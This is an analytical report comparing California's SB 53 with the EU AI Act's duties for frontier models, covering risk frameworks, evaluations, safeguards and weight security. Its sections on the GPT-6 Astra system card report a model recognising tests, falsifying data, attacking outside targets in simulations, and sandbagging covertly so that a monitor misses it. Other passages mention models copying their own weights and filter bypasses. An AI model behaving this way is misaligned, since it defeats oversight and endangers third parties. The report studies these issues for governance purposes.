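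Two companies might each have a model that could help a novice make a dangerous virus. One company accepts the risk once its safeguards block 99% of attempts to get that help, and the other accepts it at 90%. Out of every thousand attempts, 10 would succeed with the first model and 100 with the second. If both companies follow their published frameworks, California has no grounds to object to either. The AI Office could ask the second company why it accepts ten times as many failures as the first, and could find the answer inadequate.

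Under the EU rules, developers therefore partly define their own duty. Each company writes the first draft of the standard it must meet, and the AI Office can reject it. The effect of that power depends on whether the office uses it, and the office has been able to enforce Article 55 only since August 2026. Until the office tells a provider that its risk tiers are too lax, providers are in practice held to the standards they wrote.

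### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026 was an early test of the duty to follow a framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes it as the first launch that OpenAI treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model was that capable, but the model had reached the thresholds OpenAI had set on all three of its hacking tests.

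A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main rulebook for severe risks, sets out what OpenAI will do when a model reaches each capability level. One entry for High cybersecurity capability requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer doesn't want. A misaligned model that is also good at hacking might disable the controls of the company that runs it.

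The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke California's SB 53 by going ahead without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" given how little the law demands. The public launch prompted the complaint, but the clause at issue strictly concerns how OpenAI used the model inside the company.

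OpenAI had already given its answer in a note in the system card. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had gone through the full testing and governance process, and that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53.

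On the wording alone, OpenAI's critics seem to have the better case. OpenAI's reading has some support, since the words "in conjunction with" appear in the table next to a mention of long-range autonomy. But they are in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the safeguards, where a reader would look to find out what OpenAI had promised to do, has no such condition. Its heading does call the entries "guidelines", though "Require" is a strange way to begin a guideline. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous, and Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, reports that the AI commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same view.

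The facts about autonomy are less clear. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reports that the model's hacking results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and that US government testers saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work. But the model solved none of the challenges in one outside laboratory's set of realistic, multi-stage hacking scenarios. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and conceded that this would not be adequate for a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the safeguards were required, OpenAI's own account suggests that it didn't have them.

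A charge of making false statements would be harder to prove. The card's introduction states that the High label was "activating the associated safeguards", which sounds as if nothing was missing. But the card later discloses the gap and explains OpenAI's reading, and SB 53 exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The complaint led to no public finding at the time. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. A court would have had to decide whether an unclear promise means what the company intended or what an ordinary reader would understand, and SB 53 has no rule on that. Gallagher points out that there was no independent body to settle the question before the release.

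### The incentive to promise less

The dispute supports the objection that laws like SB 53 give companies a reason to promise less, because a state can fine a company for breaking a promise but not for failing to make one. OpenAI got into difficulty over one specific line in a table. The Midas Project would have had very little to complain about if the table had said that OpenAI "applies appropriate safeguards".

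Another case that Gallagher describes shows the effect of wording. In August 2025, before SB 53 applied, xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Because the limit was a specific number, anyone could see that the model exceeded it, and xAI was left arguing that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

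Google's framework is looser. It commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later that it had run additional ones. Outsiders may find the first answer unconvincing, but the commitment sets no numerical threshold that they could show Google exceeded.

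Comparing what companies wrote before and after the duties applied is a better test of the objection. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before SB 53 became law. OpenAI (2026) announced the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect and three months after the complaint.

| | April 2025 document | May 2026 document |
|---|---|---|
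| Size of harm | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident |
| Top level of hacking capability | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The same, almost word for word |
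| Response at the top level | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No response tied to the level; OpenAI judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Response one level below | Includes misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use | No response tied to the level |
| Harmful manipulation | Not one of the three main categories | Included, without tiers |

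The newer document covers much smaller disasters and adds manipulation as a kind of harm. These changes are almost certainly due to the law, since the figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from SB 53 and manipulation comes from the Code. But its promises are weaker. OpenAI copied the descriptions of dangerous capabilities into the new document without the specific actions that went with them, and removed the line behind the February dispute.

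OpenAI still calls the older document, the Preparedness Framework, "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and states that the two documents together describe its practices. The Attorney General could use that statement to argue that the older promises still count under SB 53. That argument would be harder to make than before, because OpenAI has now named a different document as its framework under the law. The ban on false statements would still apply if OpenAI claimed to be following the Preparedness Framework when it wasn't.

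The difference mattered within two months. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved appeared to have reached "Critical", the top level in the Preparedness Framework, and asked whether OpenAI would have matching safeguards in place before going further. Only the older document contains the commitment to halt development at that level.

OpenAI did later pause some internal work on another model, Astra, until it had stronger security controls, according to an August report by Fortune (2026). So a promise outside the legal framework may still have influenced the company, although the breach and a state investigation were also putting pressure on it. By then OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026).

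Anthropic also has two documents. In its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to adding certain safeguards or pausing if a model reached certain capabilities. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. Gallagher describes this framework as "significantly thinner", with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher is a critic, but the description closely matches the change in OpenAI's wording.

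In February 2026 Anthropic removed the central commitment to pause from the voluntary policy too. This is weak evidence against SB 53, because Anthropic had offered a different document for enforcement. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said Anthropic couldn't make commitments alone while its rivals were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. He said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could mean an expensive slowdown. Karnofsky doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions, but his remark suggests that precise promises have a drawback, since a company that can't dispute the wording has more reason to dispute the test results.

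Two companies are a small sample, and other things changed in the same months. Still, both chose to give California a document with fewer specific commitments than the one they had written voluntarily, as the objection predicts. But a company can't altogether withdraw or quietly ignore the framework the law requires, as it could with a voluntary one.

The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules on the grounds that AI changes so fast. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to companies writing their own, and points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, a specialist nonprofit supervised by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules that auditors check companies against.

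California could also make a smaller change, without creating a new institution, by requiring every threshold in a framework to be measurable, as the Code does, and to come with a named safeguard. Companies would still choose the thresholds and safeguards, and some would choose badly. But under this rule, OpenAI could not have satisfied the law by listing dangerous capabilities without saying how it would respond to any of them.

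## Testing models for dangerous capabilities

A risk threshold is only useful if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Developers check this with model evaluations, which are structured tests that might ask a model to correct a failed virology experiment or break into a practice computer. The EU requires providers to run these tests and to run them well. California requires large developers to publish summaries of the tests they run under their own frameworks.

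### The EU's standard for a good test

Article 55(1)(a) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to test its model with up-to-date, standardised methods, and to conduct and document adversarial testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It doesn't specify how long the tests should last or who should run them. Recital 114, part of the law's explanatory introduction, adds that providers should test in particular before a model first goes on the market, and that their own staff or independent outsiders can run the tests.

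The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice* (Samwald, Ziosi, Zacherl and colleagues, 2025) requires a signatory to complete a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. Throughout the model's life, the signatory also runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points that it chooses and justifies in its framework, such as a certain amount of training computation. It must repeat the full assessment if something seriously undermines its case for releasing the model, such as the model gaining new tools. It must also send the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a stronger one is due within a month.

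How hard the testers try matters as much as when they test. A model may fail a hacking task when it gets one attempt and no software tools, but succeed with a debugger and fifty attempts. Researchers use the term elicitation for drawing out what a model can do. Under the Code, testers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, and must give it the kind of tools customers are likely to give it. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Some of this was already normal practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records flexible limits on the length of a model's work in hacking tests, and scores over five attempts in tests related to weapons.

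The Code requires elicitation to be "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what providers themselves accept as best. So a company can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals' tests are equally weak.

The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the danger in question. A relevant PhD or three years of relevant work would usually be enough. The company must give the team:

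- suitable access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and a "helpful-only" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests;
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods;
- enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs that would make the model look less capable than it is.

Qualified outsiders who don't depend on the company financially or take direction from it must also test the model. One of the two exceptions is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which roughly means that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks and raises no new kind of danger. The reference can be a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, provided there is no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. This exception is useful for a cheaper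 version of an existing model but shouldn't help a company whose new model is the most capable yet.

The other exception applies when a company searches early for outside testers, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and can't appoint anyone qualified. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is easier to abuse because the company runs the search and judges the applicants, though it has to justify the outcome to the AI Office.

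Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, again unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding for more than 30 business days.

The company writes a model report for the AI Office explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail. The report includes every test result that bears on the risk, how the testers elicited the model's abilities, how much time and access they had, and any available reports from outside evaluators. It also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Officials can use these samples to check whether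 a model that scored zero on a weapons question didn't know the answer, or knew it and refused to give it.

Signatories must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly sends its reasons for going ahead. Signatories must publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

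### California's transparency report

California's SB 53 requires a developer to post a transparency report on its website before or when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the comparable EU disclosures go directly to regulators.

For smaller frontier developers the report is little more than a product label: the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of four things:

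1. The assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own framework.
2. The results of those assessments.
3. The extent to which outside evaluators took part.
4. Whatever else it did to fulfil the framework for this model.

A developer can put all this in its system card for the model.

The text sets no minimum standard for the testing itself. It doesn't mention elicitation, the testers' qualifications, or how much time or computing power they need. It also doesn't require outside evaluators, since a company that used none can simply report that. The California Legislature wrote that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed the industry's best practices in what they disclose.

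Developers must follow a framework that covers capability checks, which indirectly requires some testing, since a framework without any would hardly qualify. But a framework that required only one afternoon of multiple-choice questions would probably qualify, even though such a test would be almost worthless. The transparency report would then contain a short, accurate summary of that test.

### Why a duty to report can discourage testing

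If a company has to publish alarming results, each thorough test carries a risk that a weak test mostly avoids.

Suppose publishing an alarming result would cost a developer $40 million in lost sales and legal trouble. The developer can run a quick test that costs $100,000 and has a 5% chance of finding something alarming, or a thorough test that costs $2 million and has a 45% chance.

- If the results stay private, thoroughness costs an extra $1.9 million. A responsible company might well pay that to learn what it is about to sell.
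- If the company must publish, the quick test has an expected cost of $0.1 million + 5% × $40 million = $2.1 million, and the thorough one has an expected cost of $2 million + 45% × $40 million = $20 million. Thoroughness now costs an extra $17.9 million.

The reporting duty has made careful testing more than nine times as expensive, and SB 53 permits either test as long as the company's framework does. This gives the developer an incentive to choose the less careful test, though several things weaken it. Outsiders may find the danger after release, which would be more embarrassing than reporting it, and a company that chose not to look would be harder to defend in court. Employees may insist on better tests, or leave. The developer may also want to know what its model can do. The incentive remains, however, and it resembles the pressure to deny capabilities that Karnofsky described at Anthropic.

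Article 55 reduces the problem by making failure to test a violation in itself, but a company that would have to add expensive safeguards after a bad result still has a reason to test half-heartedly. The Code's rules on elicitation, outside evaluators and random samples make half-hearted testing easier to detect, but someone at the AI Office has to read the samples.

### GPT-6 Astra's system card against both lists

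OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is worth comparing with the two sets of rules because it accompanied a model that OpenAI rated as extremely dangerous in one area. The public card is separate from the model report, which goes to the AI Office and may contain more.

| Item | SB 53 | Code of Practice | GPT-6 Astra's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Public report by release | Full assessment before release; report to the AI Office | Published on release day, 3 September 2026 |
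| Basic facts | Seven items, such as release date and restrictions | Fuller description of the model and how it should behave | Include the release date and limits on hacking requests |
| Risks | Those assessed under the company's framework | Four compulsory risks, plus others it identifies | Include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, self-improvement and misalignment |
| Results | Summary | All relevant results, with methods | Scores and methods for many tests, and a verdict for each main category |
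| Elicitation | No rule | At least state of the art | Includes a helpful-only version for the most dangerous biology, and up to 64 AI subagents for hacking |
| Testers' time | No rule | At least 20 business days appropriate for most tests | Three days for one outside evaluator |
| Outside evaluators | Extent of their involvement | Required, with two exceptions | Include SecureBio, Irregular, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute |
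| Samples of output | No rule | At least five random ones per relevant test | Selected examples from some tests |
| Case for release | Other steps taken under the framework | Detailed justification, with safety margins | Public summary of a longer internal report on safeguards |

OpenAI's card for Astra discloses much more about testing than California requires. The card rates Astra under the Preparedness Framework rather than the Frontier Governance Framework, but this probably matters little for the test results because the two frameworks' capability levels are nearly the same.

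The card is most impressive on elicitation when measured against the Code. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used browser and standard research tools, then supervised it without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections. It took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it found and exploited an unknown flaw in a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top level in its framework, based on this and other evidence.

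Irregular, a security laboratory, also tested Astra's hacking. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the targets and methods differed. Still, someone who read only Irregular's findings might have placed Astra a level lower. That is a good reason to require effort in testing and to use more than one team.

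Time is the weakest item. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models, had three days, and could read the model's written reasoning on only two of them. The UK's AI Security Institute also reported that a lack of time had limited the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its planned tests of how easily Astra evades monitoring during longer tasks. The Code gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, and OpenAI's own teams may have had much longer. Still, three days is far less than 20, and it would be hard to call that adequate for testing something as difficult to pin down as deception.

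### What a test result can prove

A successful attack on a real browser proves that a model can carry one out, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have failed for reasons unrelated to its ability.

The simplest reason a test can understate a model's capabilities is that the model refuses to answer some questions. On one of OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge about biological threats, Astra scored 63%, well below the 80% warning level, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a correct answer, as a precaution, the score rose to 90%. A company that published only the first score would have given a false impression, even though the score was accurate.

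Tests can also be flawed. Astra got full marks on a set of known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that some of them were in the model's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled and used a different published one. OpenAI is also retiring a biology test in which the model had to pick out the proteins that bind to a target without being told how many there were. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that there was only one, because a label in the test software included the words "single_true". The warning levels are also rough. OpenAI set them for its three newest biology tests through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

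A newer problem is that models often recognise when they are being tested. The *Code of Practice*'s 2025 definition of deception already included a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at its maximum setting. The older GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7% of samples at the high setting. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Apollo concluded that, given Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

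OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by replaying 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and letting Astra take the next step. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra voiced suspicion of a test in 9.6% of cases, against 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI dropped every task on which either model had voiced suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This is fairly good evidence of improvement, though it can't account for suspicions that a model doesn't write down.

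Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, about 12%, sometimes by planting malicious code in other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. The 12% overstates the danger if Astra attacked only because it knew that nobody could be hurt, but the institute could not yet tell whether it did.

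The most worrying results concern sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A second AI model acted as a monitor, reading Astra's reasoning for signs of cheating. When OpenAI also instructed Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. On a programming test, it caught none of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

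The sandbagging experiments show only what Astra can do when told to, but they still weaken every reassuring result in the card. For example, OpenAI relied partly on programming and debugging tests to find that Astra falls below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The experiments don't imply that Astra held back on those tests, but a monitor reading its reasoning might not have noticed if it had.

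### How weak tests affect the two kinds of duty

Under a disclosure duty, readers have to judge for themselves how far to trust a test score. SB 53 requires summaries of assessments and results but doesn't expressly require developers to explain the limits of their tests. A summary that hid a known, serious flaw might count as misleading, but the good-faith exemption would protect an honest company that overrated its own test. OpenAI volunteered a good deal, and its *Safety overview* (2026), a short public summary of the card, includes the sandbagging finding. But on 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable, so people who read the card on the first day saw a less cautious version.

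Weak tests cause a different problem for a substantive duty. A provider can use the best methods available, satisfy Article 55(1)(a), and still misjudge a model's capabilities, because those methods can't reliably detect when a model is hiding them. The law can't require knowledge that nobody has. The error also affects other duties. If a company adds safeguards only after a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold, a false negative means the company won't add them.

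The *Code of Practice* requires a safety margin that allows for tests that failed to draw out a model's full abilities and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, but it doesn't set the margin's size. A company must also update its model report when better testing methods cast serious doubt on the old results.

A stricter rule would treat a model as dangerous until the developer could show otherwise. OpenAI already does something like this for biology. Its model Astra exceeded the warning level on three of four tests, two of which OpenAI thinks may now be too easy to be informative. OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution, a choice SB 53 leaves to the developer.

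## Reducing risk and securing models

A developer that finds a dangerous ability in its model can make the model harder to misuse, limit who can use it, or withhold it. It also has to stop people from stealing the model's weights, because a thief could remove most of the safeguards. The EU requires developers to reduce the risk, while California requires large developers to describe how they reduce it and then do what they described.

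### Two short clauses in Article 55

The EU's duties to reduce risk come from two clauses of Article 55 of the EU AI Act, *Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*. Under paragraph 1(b), a provider must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources", whether they come from developing the model, putting it on the market or using it. Under paragraph 1(d), it must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, such as the data centres that hold it.

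Paragraph 1(b) doesn't specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. On a literal reading, a company that cut the chance of a disaster from 10% to 9% has mitigated it. The AI Office would hardly accept that, but the article contains no figure it could cite. Paragraph 1(d) sets a level, "adequate", but doesn't define it. The phrase "state of the art" appears only in the clause on testing.

### Safeguards on the model

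The Code of Practice gives more detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to use "appropriate" safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". In other words, the safeguards must hold up when people try to break them. The chapter lists examples but makes none of them compulsory. The most familiar are:

- filtering the data that the model learns from;
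- training the model to refuse certain requests;
- monitoring and filtering what users send to the model and what it sends back;
- opening access in stages, for instance to vetted users first.

The right safeguard depends on how the company releases the model. A filter on users' questions works well if the model runs on the company's own servers, but not once the company publishes the weights, because anyone can then run the model without the filter. A little extra training can also undo a model's refusals. A company that publishes its weights therefore has to rely more on keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), a list of safeguards from an industry group, calls this "capability limitation" and describes it as common for large language models.

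Companies usually combine several safeguards. Suppose refusal training stops 95% of attempts to get help with a dangerous virus, and a separate filter catches 98% of attempts in its own tests. If the filter works as well on the attempts that get past the refusal training, 5% × 2% = 0.1% of all attempts succeed. But a disguise that gets a request past the refusal training may also get it past the filter. In the worst case, the filter stops none of these requests and 5% of all attempts succeed, fifty times as many.

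A company has to attack its own safeguards to find out which figure is closer to the truth. The Code therefore requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, whether anyone has bypassed them, and how likely they are to weaken. The more a company's decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard.

### Guarding the weights

The Code requires each signatory to write a Security Goal stating which attackers its security is meant to stop. Every Security Goal must include two groups of attackers.

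The attackers the Code covers include outsiders who don't work for a state. It describes an operation roughly comparable to one by ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on it. They start with major hacking infrastructure but no access to the company.

The other group is insiders, including disgruntled employees, senior managers and spies who get hired. It also includes AI models, since a model could try to copy its own weights out of the company or sabotage the training of another model.

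The compulsory list of threat actors does not include state intelligence services, which are probably the most capable of stealing a model. A signatory must add any "other expected threat actors", but it makes the initial judgement about which actors to expect. A company whose model can break into hardened operating systems would struggle to argue that no government is interested in it.

The security measures are far more concrete than the safeguards on the model. Among other things, a signatory should:

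- register every device and place that holds the weights, and set off an alert if somebody copies them to an unmanaged device;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, as appropriate, to at least a 256-bit standard;
- check at least every six months which people and software have access;
- check the backgrounds of staff who could reach unreleased weights;
- run models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments, so that they can't copy themselves out;
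- bring in outside security reviewers if its own staff lack the expertise.

The European Commission's chapter pairs each measure with an objective. A signatory can replace most of the measures with others that achieve the same objective, but it must justify each replacement in its report to the AI Office. Signatories can also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the exemption seems to compare the models' overall capabilities, and a model could be weaker overall while being better at one dangerous task.

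### When the risk is too high

A signatory can't go ahead with a model whose remaining risk it judges unacceptable. It must also act if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable, for example because hackers are getting close to defeating a filter.

The developer must then keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add safeguards or security measures, and it must repeat the assessment before proceeding, starting with identifying the risks the model poses.

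This is the closest that either regime comes to SB 1047's ban on unreasonable risk, although the company makes the first judgement. It works best for models that stay on the company's servers, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

### Where SB 53 stops

The California Legislature requires a large developer's framework to describe ten subjects, three of which cover the same matters: applying mitigations, reviewing the "adequacy of mitigations", and protecting unreleased weights.

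The duty that mentions "adequacy" requires a company to describe a review and then carry it out. Suppose a company's framework requires a committee to review the safeguards before every launch. The company must hold that review, but if the committee finds the safeguards inadequate and the framework doesn't specify what happens next, the company can release the model anyway.

Under the act's penalty clause, a large developer can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking its own framework. The clause doesn't list having weak safeguards as a violation. The legislature's remark about developers "taking due care" is in the findings at the start of the act, and no penalty attaches to it.

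The Attorney General's one argument for going further is that a document that provided for no mitigation might not count as a framework, so the company would have failed to publish one. The act defines a framework as protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and tells courts to interpret the act liberally. The argument wouldn't help much against a company whose framework provided for only weak mitigation.

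On security, the act doesn't specify which attackers companies must guard against, and it doesn't mention data centres. It also doesn't define "unreleased". The word probably covers weights that a company keeps to itself while selling access to the model, but a company could argue that it covers only models not yet on sale. A company that promises "industry-standard access controls" and has them has complied, even if a competent criminal group could get past them within days.

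Other law still applies, because the act states that its duties are in addition to existing ones. For example, victims of a disaster could sue a careless developer for negligence.

### A dangerous result a week before release

A hypothetical large developer has signed the Code and is subject to both laws. It plans to release a new model on Monday 15 March. On Monday 8 March, its testers report that the model gives novices meaningful help with making a known dangerous virus, which meets the company's own threshold for biological weapons. None of its earlier models has reached that threshold. The model refuses plain requests for such help, but the company hasn't finished the filter for the model's answers, and nobody has tested whether the refusals survive a determined attack.

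Article 55 and the Code don't forbid a release just because the model passes the threshold. The company's framework must already at least outline the safeguards needed at each risk tier, so the company should know which ones are missing. It must add those safeguards, test them by trying to break them, and decide again whether the remaining risk is acceptable, with a margin for error. It should also reconsider its security, since the weights would now be more dangerous if stolen.

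Time is the main difficulty. The company can reuse any part of its earlier assessment that still holds, but the Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most tests, and only five remain. Tests that started on 8 March and took 20 business days would run into April.

A well-prepared company might still manage it. The Code requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, so this company had reason to build and test the filter early. Otherwise, it will probably have to postpone the release, or limit it to vetted customers if that makes the risk acceptable. Vetting doesn't guarantee that it will. An October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, warns that programmes for vetted customers can materially change a model's biological risk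 and get less consistent attention in testing than ordinary releases.

The company might be tempted to raise the threshold. A signatory must approve its framework at least two weeks before release, which here means by 1 March, but it isn't clear whether that deadline applies to later updates. Either way, the company would have to give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. It would also have to record how and why it made the change, which would be hard to justify days after a model had crossed the old threshold.

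The company doesn't have to notify the AI Office on 8 March, because a bad test result isn't a serious incident. The office will normally learn of the result from the model report, by the day of release. The company doesn't need the office's approval to release the model.

Under SB 53, whether the company must delay the release depends on the wording of its framework. If it promised not to release such a model until outside experts had tried and failed to defeat its safeguards, it has to wait. If it promised only "safeguards appropriate to the assessed risk", it can decide that the untested refusals are appropriate and release the model on 15 March. It can also rewrite the promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

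The company must summarise the result in its public transparency report, though it can redact details that would help someone make a weapon. OES would hear about the finding directly only if the company had also assessed the risk from its own use of the model, and then only in a regular summary.

So a cautious customer might learn more from the Californian document, while European officials would know far more than either the customer or the state of California. What a regulator could prove a year later depends on what the company did:

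| What the company did | What the AI Office could prove | What California's Attorney General could prove |
|---|---|---|
| Released the model without a safeguard that its framework promised at this threshold | That it departed from its own method, which is strong evidence of a failure to mitigate | A violation, without having to show that the safeguard would have mattered |
| Followed a vague framework, but well-known tricks defeat the model's refusals | Possibly a breach of Article 55(1)(b), if the office can show that the mitigation fell short | No violation |
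| Left the test result out of its public report | Probably no breach, if the office received the result | A violation, because the report lacks a summary that the law requires |
| Lost the weights to a criminal gang because staff could log in with only a password | Probably a breach of Article 55(1)(d), because the Code lists a second login check | A violation only if the framework promised such a check |

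A duty to reduce risk should achieve most when a developer's framework is vague, since California can do nothing about vagueness. The AI Office also has its hardest task in these cases, because it must say how much mitigation would have been enough.

### How much is "adequate"?

The Code's glossary does little to clarify "appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Mitigation is meant to make the risk acceptable, and a risk is acceptable if it meets the criteria in the company's framework. What counts as appropriate therefore depends on the company's own judgement. The AI Office can challenge that judgement but has no official figure to measure it against.

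The Code's recitals say that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art. It is hard to say what the state of the art is for safeguards. Sudarshan and Righetti (2026), in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, found no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, how they compare, or how they should get stronger as models do. The Frontier Model Forum made no claim about which combination of safeguards works best, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to new kinds of attack.

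One filter might block 99.9% of a fixed list of dangerous questions but take an expert 10 hours to bypass, while another blocks 98% of the same questions but takes an expert 100 hours. The first is better against many curious amateurs, and the second is better against one determined terrorist with training. A company could choose whichever measure makes its own filter look better and call the result adequate.

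In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint. She argues that the office is enforcing against definitions it has little power over, and that companies don't have to disclose that their most important decisions, such as what "safe" means or when to stop testing, are judgements. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. This would use disclosure to address a weakness in a substantive duty. It would make companies easier to compare, but officials would still have to decide whose choices were good enough.

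According to GovAI's report, the present rules leave providers "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate and document biological risks. GovAI recommends that companies also specify a response to each capability threshold, report how well their safeguards withstand attack, and report in a standard format how much a model helps someone with biology. A specified response would have helped in the example above by replacing an argument about what was "appropriate" with a list of things to do before 15 March.

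"Adequate" is just as vague when applied to security, but the vagueness matters less there because signatories and inspectors have a long list of measures to compare a company's protection with. A company with no register of where its weights are would find it harder to claim that its protection is adequate than a company with a mediocre filter would.

### Standards and guidance by late 2026

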